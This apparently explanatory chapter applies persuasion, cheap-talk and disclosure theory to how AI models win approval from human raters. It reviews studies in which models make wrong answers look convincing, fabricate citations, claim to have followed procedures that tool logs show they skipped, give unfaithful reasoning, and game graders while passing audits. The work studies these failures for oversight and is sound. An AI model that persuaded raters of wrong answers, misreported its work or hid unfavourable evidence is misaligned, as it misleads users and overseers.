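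As long as the rater keeps her old beliefs, raising the new policy's figure above 80% would gain more approvals, because each additional wrong answer that looks convincing adds one. At 100%, she would approve all 400 wrong answers. In practice, the increase slows because it is hard to make the last wrong answers look right and because training penalizes moving far from the starting model.

The change raises the share of answers that look convincing from 62% to 86%, and a rater who judges hundreds of answers might well notice. But the same rise would occur if the model still followed the old rule and had become right about 94% of the time. Developers train models partly to make them more accurate, so she has an innocent explanation for the rise. She can tell from the share of convincing answers that something has changed, but not whether the model has become better at answering or better at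 persuading.

She could learn the difference by finding out which answers were right. Out of 50 convincing answers, she would expect about 44 to be right under the old policy and about 31 under the new one, so even a small sample would reveal the change. But developers use raters in the first place because establishing correctness is expensive. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) points to theoretical work on how a receiver can infer a committed sender's rule from repeated observations. This takes time, and each update to the model makes part of what the rater has learned obsolete.

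### Raters who know the policy but reason imperfectly

Telling raters the policy would not make them ideal Bayesians. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested this with 400 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who each answered 20 questions about two urns. The screen showed the probability that the computer had picked each urn and the proportions of red and blue balls in both. The worker then saw the colour of one ball and guessed which urn it came from, earning three cents for each correct guess. The urns correspond to right and wrong answers, the ball to the justification, and the proportions of balls to the model's policy.

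Tang and Ho gave one group a prior of 40% for urn X and the other a prior of 20%. They chose the balls so that a red one led to the same set of correct posteriors in both groups, from 20% to 90%. Bayesian workers in both groups would have chosen X whenever its posterior was above one half. The two groups behaved differently, so the prior affected the workers in ways that Bayes' rule does not allow. Their choices also shifted gradually from Y to X as the posterior rose, instead of switching at one half.

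Tang and Ho explain this with two changes to the theory. The first is a random element in choice, so that people usually but not always pick the better option. If q is the receiver's belief in X, then

probability of choosing X = 1 / (1 + e^−β(2q − 1))

where a larger β means less randomness. With β = 5, people who believe X is 60% likely choose it 73% of the time. This is the same curve that reward models use to predict preferences, with expected payoffs in place of scores. Their second change pulls the receiver's belief part of the way from the correct posterior towards some reference belief. Compared with a model in which workers were either Bayesian or guessing at random, this one cut the prediction error by more than half in both groups.

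A sender who faces such receivers needs stronger evidence. The prosecutor's method would bring beliefs to exactly 50%, where only half of these receivers would do what he wants. In the experiment's group with the 40% prior, the most effective evidence raised the posterior to between 60% and 70%.

Tang and Ho's formula gives a best target of about 68% at β = 5. Suppose that 40% of answers are right and the approval threshold is one half. Evidence aimed at 50% would get two thirds of the wrong answers past a Bayesian rater, while evidence aimed at 68% gets only about 28% of them past the noisier raters. Random errors by raters can therefore lead to more honest justifications, provided the sender has adapted to those errors.

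Cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005, describes people who know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A cursed rater knows that 62% of answers look convincing, but underestimates how much more often right answers look convincing than wrong ones. So her belief ends up between her prior and the correct posterior.

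If a cursed rater's belief moves only 80% of the way to the correct posterior, the model in the running example must raise that posterior to 85% before she approves, which lowers the highest false positive rate from 37.5% to about 26%. But she also underreacts to warning signs. If a model is right 85% of the time and a suspicious passage should lower her belief to 79%, her belief falls only to just above 80%, and she still approves.

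Tang and Ho also describe de Clippel and Zhang's study of how mistakes in probabilistic inference change the sender's best evidence. For a large class of these mistakes, the sender can still use the concave closure to find the best evidence, although the ceiling moves. The unaware rater falls outside this class because her mistake is about the policy itself. Every worker in the urn experiment could read the proportions on the screen, which is more information than AI raters usually get.

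### Training language models as Bayesian persuaders

Researchers have begun to use language models as senders, and their experiments show how hard the two premises are to reproduce. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, the sender tried to change a receiver's opinion of a claim, measured on a seven-point scale running from strong opposition to strong support. The claims came from four collections of human arguments and debates. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 2,700 examples and rewarded it for moving the receiver towards support. The trained senders became more persuasive.

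Training produced modest gains. With a single message, the sender moved the receiver by an average of −0.01 points before training and 0.03 after. With three rounds of messages, the average rose from 0.21 to 0.38. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, achieved 0.23 with a single message and 1.27 with three rounds. The choice of receiver also mattered more than training. The untrained small model moved Mistral-7B-Instruct by 1.21 points with a single message but had no effect on the Llama receiver.

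The setup departs from both of the theory's premises. The sender's prompt included the true state, and nothing committed the sender to a rule. The receiver's weights stayed fixed throughout training, so it could not learn to discount the sender's messages as the sender improved. The experiment therefore models feedback training against a fixed reward model better than it models a prosecutor facing a judge who knows the prosecutor's methods.

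The paper also compares its results with the theory's prediction that persuasion works best on receivers with intermediate priors. The gains were larger at medium to high priors, which only partly fits the prediction, because persuasion should gain little from a receiver who already agrees.

Earlier work supplied the missing knowledge by writing the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, instead have the persuader describe its own honesty. A seller might say that if the car were bad, there would be an 80% chance of its lying about it. The receiver can put this figure into Bayes' rule. In a simple version, the highest admitted rate of lying that still wins acceptance is

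(prior × gain from accepting something good) / ((1 − prior) × loss from accepting something bad)

With the running example's prior of 60%, a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, this is 37.5%, the same as the ceiling on the false positive rate.

He and colleagues tested the method in everyday scenarios, such as a horticulturist persuading a sceptical neighbour to try vertical farming. In one set of 1,000 cases, the persuader was DeepSeek-V3.1 and the receivers were language models briefed on Bayesian persuasion. Receivers accepted 98% of proposals when the message showed the calculation and 85% when it made the same argument in ordinary language. They accepted 21% after a simple appeal and 38% after one with stronger rhetoric.

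A second test suggests that much of this effect came from the appearance of reasoning. Briefed receivers accepted 80% of proposals when the calculations were correct, 75% when the numbers were irrelevant to the decision, and 56% when the arithmetic was wrong, so they were checking it to some extent. Receivers without the briefing accepted 55%, 47% and 26%, respectively. He and colleagues caution that the irrelevant version kept the structure of a calculation, so its advantage over the wrong one is an upper limit on the effect of seeming authoritative. In a blind comparison of messages, 25 AI researchers preferred the Bayesian ones 63% of the time. Some said that the explicit calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they had not fully verified them.

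The method does not solve the commitment problem. A persuader could admit to misleading people 37.5% of the time while doing so 80% of the time, and the receiver would see the same statement as if the figure were true. He et al. acknowledge that perfect commitment is impossible in a single exchange, and argue that admitting to some dishonesty makes the claim more believable. They measure success by acceptance, so a persuader that understated its dishonesty would score just as well. Such a statement is useful to a rater only if someone has checked it against the model's record.

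In an earlier proposal, *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) reverse the roles by training a small model to advise a large one. For each problem, the researchers prepared seven pieces of information about how to solve it. The small model learned which signals to send, and the large model, whose weights stayed fixed, used them to write its answer. With GPT-2 as the adviser, they report average improvements of 16.1% in mathematical reasoning and 13.7% in code generation. The sender is rewarded more when the receiver's answer improves, so it has no incentive to make wrong answers look right.

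## Hard evidence and cheap talk in AI justifications

A rater who does not know the model's policy can still learn from a justification that the model could not have produced for a wrong answer. Few parts of an AI answer meet that standard, and some that appear to are no harder to produce than a plain assertion.

### Two definitions

With cheap talk, the sender can send the same messages in every state of the world, and the choice of message doesn't directly affect payoffs, so an AI model can write "this program works" about any program. A message is hard evidence for a claim if the sender can send it only in states where the claim is true. A receiver who sees it can rule out every state where the claim is false, whatever the sender wants.

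Hard evidence often supports a narrower claim than the one the rater cares about. If the rater runs two tests and a program passes both, she knows that it passes those tests, but it could still be wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 programs are right, and half of the 400 wrong ones also pass both tests. A program that passes is then right with probability 600/800, or 75%, which is below the running example's approval threshold of 80%, so she still shouldn't approve it. With a harder test that only 40 of the wrong programs pass, the probability is 600/640, or about 94%, so she should approve a program that passes.

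*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work into models of hard evidence and models of cheap talk, and studies the cases in between, where a sender can lie but lying lowers the sender's payoff. Citations in AI answers can be one of these intermediate cases, depending on how often someone checks them.

### Why talk carries less information as interests diverge

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a sender can convey when it can say anything without penalty and the receiver allows for its motives. The sender knows a number that the receiver does not. It sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither party could gain by changing its own behavior alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number lies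 in.

Suppose an answer's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The rater wants to give a grade equal to the quality, the sender wants a grade 10 points higher, and each loses the square of the distance from the grade they want. The sender cannot credibly state the exact quality, because if the rater believed such claims, a sender with an answer worth 50 would claim 60, and the rater would learn to subtract 10.

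Two vague claims can still be credible, though. Suppose the sender calls answers below 30 "weak" and the rest "strong". The rater gives weak answers 15 and strong answers 65, the averages of the two ranges. A sender whose answer is worth 30 would like a grade of 40, which is 25 points from both grades, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Senders with worse answers want a grade closer to 15, and senders with better answers want one closer to 65.

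The same calculation for other gaps between the two parties gives these results:

| Extra points the sender wants | Most ranges that words can distinguish | Rater's typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 |

In the last row the rater does no better than with no message at all. Even a sender who wants a single extra point can convey only seven grades of quality. Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. They may not, because there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that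 these equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

### Why "I am confident" conveys nothing

A sender that earns 1 for approval and 0 otherwise wants the same verdict for every answer, so it has even less in common with the rater than a sender who wants 25 extra points. If writing "I am confident" won more approvals than leaving it out, the sender would write it on every answer, right or wrong. In the running example, 60% of answers are right, so 60% of the answers marked "I am confident" would be right. A rater who knows this would still put the chance that an answer is right at 60%, below her threshold, and reject it. The phrase therefore cannot win approvals from a rater who knows how the sender is rewarded. The same reasoning applies to "I checked this carefully" and "experts agree".

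A model's claims of confidence become informative again if its reward depends on whether its answers are right. Suppose developers give a model 1 point for a confident right answer, take away 4 for a confident wrong one, and give 0 when it writes "I am unsure". If the model's chance of being right is q, a confident answer scores q − 4(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above 80%. A model trained to the optimum would then write "I am confident" on exactly the answers that the rater would want to approve. But this only works when the developers know the right answer. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, summarizes an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and evaluation instead reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty.

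### What a rater can check

Most AI answers mix several kinds of support. They differ in what a check would establish and how much work it takes.

| Part of the justification | What a successful check establishes | Effort | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a supplied text | The text contains these words | Seconds, with a text search | Whether the passage supports the answer in context |
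| Citation | The work exists | Minutes, sometimes longer | Whether the work supports the claim, unless the rater reads it |
| Unit tests | The program passes these tests | Low, if the rater can run the code | How the program behaves on other inputs |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its axioms | Low for the proof, higher for the statement | Whether the formal statement matches the claim in words |
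| Tool-call log | The model made these calls | Low, if the rater has the log | What the model did with the results |
| Stated confidence | Nothing, for a single answer | Many answers with known truth | Whether this answer is right |
| Stated reasoning | Each step is valid | High, and often needs an expert | Whether these steps produced the answer |

A citation or test result becomes hard evidence only when the rater checks it or knows that someone else has. A model can write a citation whether or not the work exists, so a citation that nobody looks up is cheap talk, even though it looks like evidence. Similarly, a model can type "12 tests passed" without running any, whereas a report that comes straight from the testing program is hard evidence.

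Quotations from a supplied text are the easiest justifications to check. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had time to read perhaps a fifth of each passage, but searching it for a quoted sentence would take them a few seconds and would expose an invented quotation. The model still chooses which sentence to quote, and the next section discusses what a rater can infer from the sentences it leaves out.

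### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Machine-checked proof is the hardest evidence in the table. Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions, unless the kernel has a bug, which is very unlikely. This is true whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, and whatever the author stood to gain.

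The rater no longer has to read the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but she still has to read the statement. Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 in the natural numbers, because it defines subtraction there to stop at zero. A theorem about every even prime greater than 2 is true whatever it claims, because no such number exists. Authors can also leave a gap with a placeholder or add their own axioms, so she should confirm that the proof relies on neither. These checks are much shorter than reading the proof, but they require someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language.

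A mathematics manuscript may contain a Lean proof of one theorem, an ordinary written proof of another, and an introduction claiming that both are new and important. The Lean proof certifies only the first theorem. An expert has to check the second, and the introduction's claims are cheap talk until someone searches the literature.

During training, a model rewarded for proofs that pass a proof assistant's kernel can earn the reward only by proving formal statements that are true. But if the model also writes those statements, it can earn more by making them easier than the problems they are supposed to express. Developers can prevent this by setting the statements in advance.

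### The citation study

Naboulsi tested whether models fabricate citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced. The usual explanation is that they cannot recall a suitable source and produce a plausible one instead. He pre-registered the study, publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

He wrote 900 questions, divided equally between US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, a third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones and a third had no correct citation. Twelve versions of openly available models answered them, four from each of three families: a base model with no fine-tuning and versions from the supervised fine-tuning, preference training and final release stages.

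Each model answered each question under four prompts. One asked only the question, one requested at least two academic citations, one encouraged the model to admit uncertainty, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The models gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases and used a language model with web search to judge the unresolved cases. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, so an answer without citations did not count as fabricated.

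On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Base models rarely cite anything, which explains part of the rise. Only 5% of answers from one base model, OLMo-2, contained a citation, compared with 76% for its final release. Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, and they did not increase further in the final release. The study therefore gives only limited support to the idea that human preferences are the main cause.

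The clearest result came from changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed. When the prompt asked for citations, trained models fabricated citations in 73.7% of answers, up from 34.2%. For base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. This gap shrank to 41.5 points when Naboulsi added three more models. The only base model among them, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as the trained models did.

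Answer length does not explain the effect, since trained models invented sources in only about 45% of answers when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. A user who asks these models for sources, hoping for hard evidence, is therefore about twice as likely to get an answer with at least one invented source as a user who asks only for a long answer.

Naboulsi's main prediction about training was that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure questions, where he thought the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it rose about as much on questions about well-known works. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. With fifteen, it had an 83% chance, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. This counts against the idea that training teaches models to fabricate selectively where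 an honest answer is hardest to give.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of the citations, such as their number and how plausible their format looked, with no information about whether the works existed. When it compared answers from the base and final versions of a model family absent from its training data, it preferred the final version 86% of the time. This preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward model that rewarded the number of sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. Naboulsi did not show that any real reward model does this.

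He answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". Trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources it cannot recall will invent them even if training never rewarded invention. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the results.

The study also showed that checking citations is harder than it seems. Database checks matched Naboulsi's hand labels only 46% of the time in an early sample, and adding the language-model judge raised this to 96%. Later he examined 20 citations that the databases had confirmed as real and found that 8 were fabricated. He had the judge re-examine thousands of similar cases, which increased the main effect from 33.5 to 47.8 points.

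About a fifth of the citations the judge called fabricated were real, according to a hand check for which Naboulsi did all the labelling himself. The judge never flagged a real work cited for a claim it does not support, so the study measures whether sources exist, not whether they support the answer.

The theory of lying costs suggests that a rater may not need to check every citation. Suppose a citation raises an answer's chance of approval by 20 percentage points if nobody checks it, but a fabricated one lowers the chance by 80 points if a rater checks it. If nobody ever checks, invented citations are rewarded as much as real ones. Fabricating raises the expected chance of approval only if raters check less than 20% of citations. Above that rate, a model trained to the optimum would stop inventing sources, so even unchecked citations would be credible.

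### Claims about procedure

An auditor may ask an AI assistant to open each file separately, and the assistant may reply that it has. *The Compliance Gap* compares such claims about how a task was done with tool-call logs, which are the surrounding software's records of each action a model takes. These logs are hard evidence of which files the model opened because the software writes them, not the model.

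In the first experiment, six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, had to check 50 files. When the request was just "check these files", none of them read the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none. The paper calls the difference between how often a model agrees and how often it complies the compliance gap, which was 100 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.

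This main result depends on how the request is worded. When the request explicitly banned batch reading, compliance ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. Removing the batch-reading tool raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%, and a single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 cases where the researcher tried it.

Compliance also varied by task. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%. The paper's explanation is that raters can see and reward written reasons but cannot see the order in which a model performed its steps. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not vary the reward.

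In another experiment, ten volunteers read only the text from 29 sessions and judged whether the model had followed the procedure. The main analysis excludes one volunteer who had information about the tool calls. Agreement among the other nine was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models had complied in 15 of the 29 sessions, and the majority of raters did not recognise compliance in any of them. Six language models judging the same sessions were right 40% to 53% of the time on average. The paper compares this with 33% for random guessing among three categories, but a judge who called every session compliant would have scored 52%.

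The paper argues that no reader could do better, however skilled. It relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Suppose models comply in half of all sessions, and the sentence "I read each file" appears in 90% of compliant sessions and 60% of the others. A rater who sees the sentence should raise her estimate of the probability that the model complied from 50% to 60%, and no cleverer reading of the sentence can improve on that.

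The paper's conclusion that text reveals nothing about the gap depends on a further stated premise, that the part of a model's behaviour the text does not predict is statistically independent of the text. If behaviour is either compliance or non-compliance, this holds only when the text reveals everything or nothing about it. In the example, the rater estimates 60% with the sentence and 20% without it, so the size of her possible errors depends on the text and the assumption fails. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion. How much a model's words reveal about its actions has to be measured, and nine non-expert volunteers judging 29 sessions is a small sample.

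According to the paper's other theorem, a gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. The proof shows that two models can earn the same reward while behaving differently. The conclusion that training will favour the less compliant one also depends on the assumption that models take whichever shortcut requires the least effort, which is plausible but does not follow from the mathematics.

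*The Compliance Gap* also considers Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk as a model of what AI systems tell users, but prefers the view that feedback training turns those statements into Bayesian persuasion. By the definitions above, however, "I read each file" is cheap talk, because the AI system can write it whether or not it opened the files, and nothing binds the system to a rule that the rater knows. The sentence could still mislead a rater who overestimates how often it is true.

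The volunteers' results also fit poorly with successful persuasion. If the models' words had persuaded them, they would have accepted the claims in the 15 sessions where the models had complied, but the majority never credited the models with compliance. The paper is still right that, in practice, a rater who needs to know what a model did should look at the log.

A log can show that a model opened a file, but not that the file's contents influenced the answer. The study addressed this by planting errors in the files and measuring how many the models found, which gives a rater evidence of whether the models read the files or only opened them.

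### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. A rater can use this text as an argument for the answer or as a report on how the model reached it, and these uses require different checks.

A model's stated reasoning can be hard evidence when read as an argument. If the premises are true and each step follows from the one before, the conclusion is true even if the model reached it in some other way, though checking the steps takes effort. The reasoning can also be read as a report of how the model reached its answer, and that report is cheap talk unless researchers can compare it with what the model computed. A rater who relies on a sentence such as "I considered the alternative reading and ruled it out" is relying on the report.

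*The Compliance Gap* reviews research from 2023 to 2025 on whether models' reports of their own reasoning are accurate. Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations can be after-the-fact rationalisations, and Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed this in ordinary use. Lanham and colleagues found that the first few words of the reasoning disproportionately influenced the answer, whatever came later. Cheng and colleagues found that elaborate reasoning makes it harder for people to notice when a model has made something up. A detailed report can therefore make a rater worse at judging the answer it accompanies.

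More recent studies discussed by Naboulsi have mixed results. Ren and colleagues (2026) checked correct answers to science and mathematics problems for invalid shortcuts, such as trying out candidate answers instead of deriving one. They found shortcuts in 2.2% of correct answers to easy problems and 37.4% of those to the hardest. Their detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, so the true figures are probably higher. A rater who checked only the final answers would have approved all of these solutions, but an expert who read the reasoning could have caught many of the shortcuts.

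Stated reasoning can also reveal things that other checks miss. Qi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model often reasoned about how it was being graded, and they flagged attempts to please the grader in 27% of episodes. In the standard automated audit, however, the model seemed as well behaved overall as before the training.

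The theory suggests that this advantage depends on leaving the reasoning out of the reward. If raters or reward models score the reasoning, training will favour reasoning that looks good to them, and remarks about pleasing the grader will become rarer whether or not the underlying behaviour changes.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations instead of relying on what it writes. In Naboulsi's study, a simple classifier used the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model to distinguish its real citations from its fabricated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 on questions left out of its training. A classifier trained on general true and false statements scored 0.43 on the same citations, no better than chance. The first classifier's score shows that the activations contain information about the citations that a rater who reads only the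 answer does not have, but Naboulsi cautions that it does not show that the model knows which citations are fake.

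## Unraveling: when hiding evidence gives the sender away, and when it does not

Even if a rater can check every piece of evidence she sees, the model still selects which pieces to show her. That selection may not help the model. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a sender gains nothing by withholding evidence if the receiver treats whatever is missing as bad news.

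### Why silence means the worst

Suppose a program's test report gives a score from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. The model can attach the report to its answer or leave it off, but it can't alter the score. If models never attached reports, the rater would expect an average score of 3, so a model with a 5 would do better by attaching its report. Once all the 5s are visible, a missing report means a score from 1 to 4. The average is then 2.5, so a model with a 4 gains by attaching its report too. The average falls to 2, so models with a 3 attach theirs, and then to 1.5, so models with a 2 do the same. After that, a missing report can only mean a 1. Economists call this process unraveling.

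Vague statements unravel in the same way. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples, and the law forbids false labels. Buyers who read "at least six apples" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. They should assume that a box without a label is empty.

Milgrom's proof uses the rule that a calibrated receiver's posteriors average to her prior. A sender can always show everything, so it will never send a report that leaves the receiver's estimate below the truth. If none of her estimates are too low and they are correct on average, none can be too high. Her estimates are therefore the same as if she had seen all the evidence.

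Grossman stresses that buyers need no experience with the seller and only have to work out who would gain from staying silent. This is a large advantage over the earlier models, where a rater has to know how often the policy makes wrong answers look convincing. Here she only has to know that the policy has the evidence and that its reward rises with her opinion of the answer.

The argument also needs free disclosure, reliable checking and a rater who assumes the worst. Milgrom points out another, easily missed condition, that the buyer in his main model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

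Approval thresholds also weaken the unraveling argument, especially for models that raters already trust. Grossman's seller earns more for every improvement in the buyer's opinion, while a model judged by approval only needs the rater's confidence to reach a threshold. If the model is already accurate enough for her to approve its answers without evidence, unraveling does not occur. If it is right only 60% of the time and her threshold is 80%, she rejects answers without evidence, so the model has to show its evidence whenever that evidence is good enough.

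### When the sender may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, set out the model that grew from this work. With some probability, the manager has no information and cannot prove that he has none. When a manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether he has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without giving themselves away.

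Suppose an answer's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender has no evidence about it with probability q. Let T be the quality the rater expects when she sees no evidence. A sender with evidence shows it if it reveals a quality above T and hides it otherwise.

Silence then comes from two groups. A share q of all answers have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A share (1 − q)T have evidence that the sender hides, and their average quality is T/2. T has to equal the average over both groups:

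T = (q × 1/2 + (1 − q)T × T/2) / (q + (1 − q)T)

Multiplying out gives

(1 − q)T² + 2qT − q = 0

and the positive solution is

T = √q / (1 + √q)

If q is 0.25, T is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Out of 1,200 answers, 300 have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. Of the other 900, the sender hides the evidence for the 300 with quality below 1/3, which average 1/6. The 600 answers without disclosed evidence therefore average 1/3, as the equation requires.

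Even a small doubt about whether evidence exists lets the sender hide a lot of bad evidence. If 1% of answers have no evidence, the sender can hide the worst 9% of the rest, and if 4% have none, it can hide the worst 17%. The sender hides more as the share of answers without evidence grows but, as Smith shows, never hides evidence of average quality or better.

The rater is right on average about silent answers, but she can no longer tell them apart. With q at 0.25, she values every silent answer at 1/3, even one whose hidden evidence puts its quality at 0.05. In a pairwise comparison, that answer would beat one that discloses evidence of a quality of 0.3. She also undervalues answers that have no evidence, since their average quality is 1/2.

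An AI agent can also end up without evidence by not looking for it. If raters mark down answers that report a failed test, training may favour a model that skips the tests, and its silence would then be honest. Dye's model treats q as fixed, so it doesn't cover this possibility.

### Disclosure costs and claims that nobody can check

Smith traces a different explanation for silence to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). If showing evidence costs the sender c, it does so only when the rater's opinion rises by more than c. The sender at the threshold T is indifferent, which gives

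T − c = average quality of everything below T

With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is T/2, so T = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, the sender hides the worst 20% of evidence, and the rater correctly values an answer without evidence at 0.1. If the cost is 0.5 or more, the sender shows nothing.

On average, the sender gains nothing from these disclosures, because a calibrated rater's opinions still average 0.5 whatever the sender shows. It also loses 0.1 on 80% of its answers. Smith notes that the firm would rather commit never to disclose. For an AI model, the loss could come from a training penalty on long answers, or from the space that caveats take up in a short reply. Scores that reward length would reduce this loss.

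He also warns that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear being sued. Developers who reward a model for admitting failures would similarly give it a reason to disclose them, apart from anything the rater infers from silence.

Unraveling also stops when the rater cannot check what she sees. If false labels carried no penalty, every seller would label the box "100 apples". Grossman shows that a warranty can replace verifiable statements if buyer and seller can both observe a later event, such as a breakdown. A lawyer, for example, could charge $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one. Buyers then conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is hiding low quality, just as they do when a label is missing. The scoring scheme in the previous section, which takes away four points for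 a confident wrong answer, works like a warranty.

### Receivers who give silence the benefit of the doubt

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people reason as the theory requires. In their laboratory game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both players for their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback.

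Senders in the experiment withheld bad news because doing so benefited them. When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a rater who values answers without evidence at 0.5 leads the sender to hide the evidence for every answer below 0.5, and those answers average 0.25. If she is more sceptical and values them at 0.3, the hidden answers average 0.15. Her estimate is always twice the true average, because the sender adjusts to whatever she believes.

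Repeated feedback would gradually correct this. A rater who learned that silent answers were worth 0.25 would lower her estimate to 0.25, then find that they were now worth 0.125, and so on towards zero. But people who rate AI answers seldom get such feedback, while a training run gives the sender feedback on every answer it scores. Raters therefore mostly lack the conditions in which receivers in the experiment learned to be sceptical, although those receivers were playing a simple game, not judging AI answers.

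*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be especially suspicious of a sender who disclosed only one of the two, but receivers did not become more sceptical. Suppose a rater is judging a program on correctness and speed. If a model reports good test results but leaves out the running time, she ought to wonder about the running time, but the experiment suggests that she may not. If so, a model trained on raters' actual responses would have less reason to disclose the second attribute than the senders in the experiment thought they had.

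### Two facts chosen from ten

Often the model has many facts and can show only a few, because the answer has to be short or the rater has little time. Milgrom also studied this case, using a salesman who has N observations about a product and a buyer who can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that every other observation is no better than the worst one she has seen.

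Suppose each relevant fact favours a right answer with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and that half of all answers are right. If two facts drawn at random both favour the answer, the rater should believe that it is right with probability

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84%

If the model instead picks the two facts from ten, it can show two favourable ones whenever at least two of the ten are favourable. Almost every right answer meets this condition. A wrong answer fails it only if none of the ten facts is favourable (a 2.8% chance) or exactly one is (12.1%), so 85% of wrong answers meet it too. The correct belief that the answer is right is then 1/(1 + 0.85), or about 54%.

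| Facts to choose from | Right answers with two favourable facts to show | Wrong answers with two favourable facts to show | Correct belief after seeing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 97% | 47% | 67% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 85% | 54% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

The two facts are true and relevant in every row, so a rater who checks them will find nothing wrong. The rows differ in how hard the facts were to find. With a threshold of 80%, a rater who treats the chosen facts as a random draw approves 85% of wrong answers. A rater who knows that the model chose them from ten approves none, but she also rejects the right answers.

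If the model could show five of the ten facts instead of two, five favourable ones would justify a belief of about 86%, because 95% of right answers have at least five favourable facts and only 15% of wrong answers do. Two randomly chosen facts would justify roughly the same belief if both were favourable. Showing all ten facts is more informative still. Each unfavourable fact then cancels a favourable one, so six favourable facts and four unfavourable ones justify the same belief as those two random facts.

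Raters often do not know how many facts the model chose from. If a rater thinks two and ten are equally likely, her belief after seeing two favourable facts should be 61%. This is closer to the figure for ten because a larger pool is more likely to contain them, so good evidence is a small sign that the model had a lot to choose from.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders tried to influence a receiver by disclosing verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The experiment measured the effect of selecting evidence separately from the effect of concealing it. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions, and selection mattered more than concealment.

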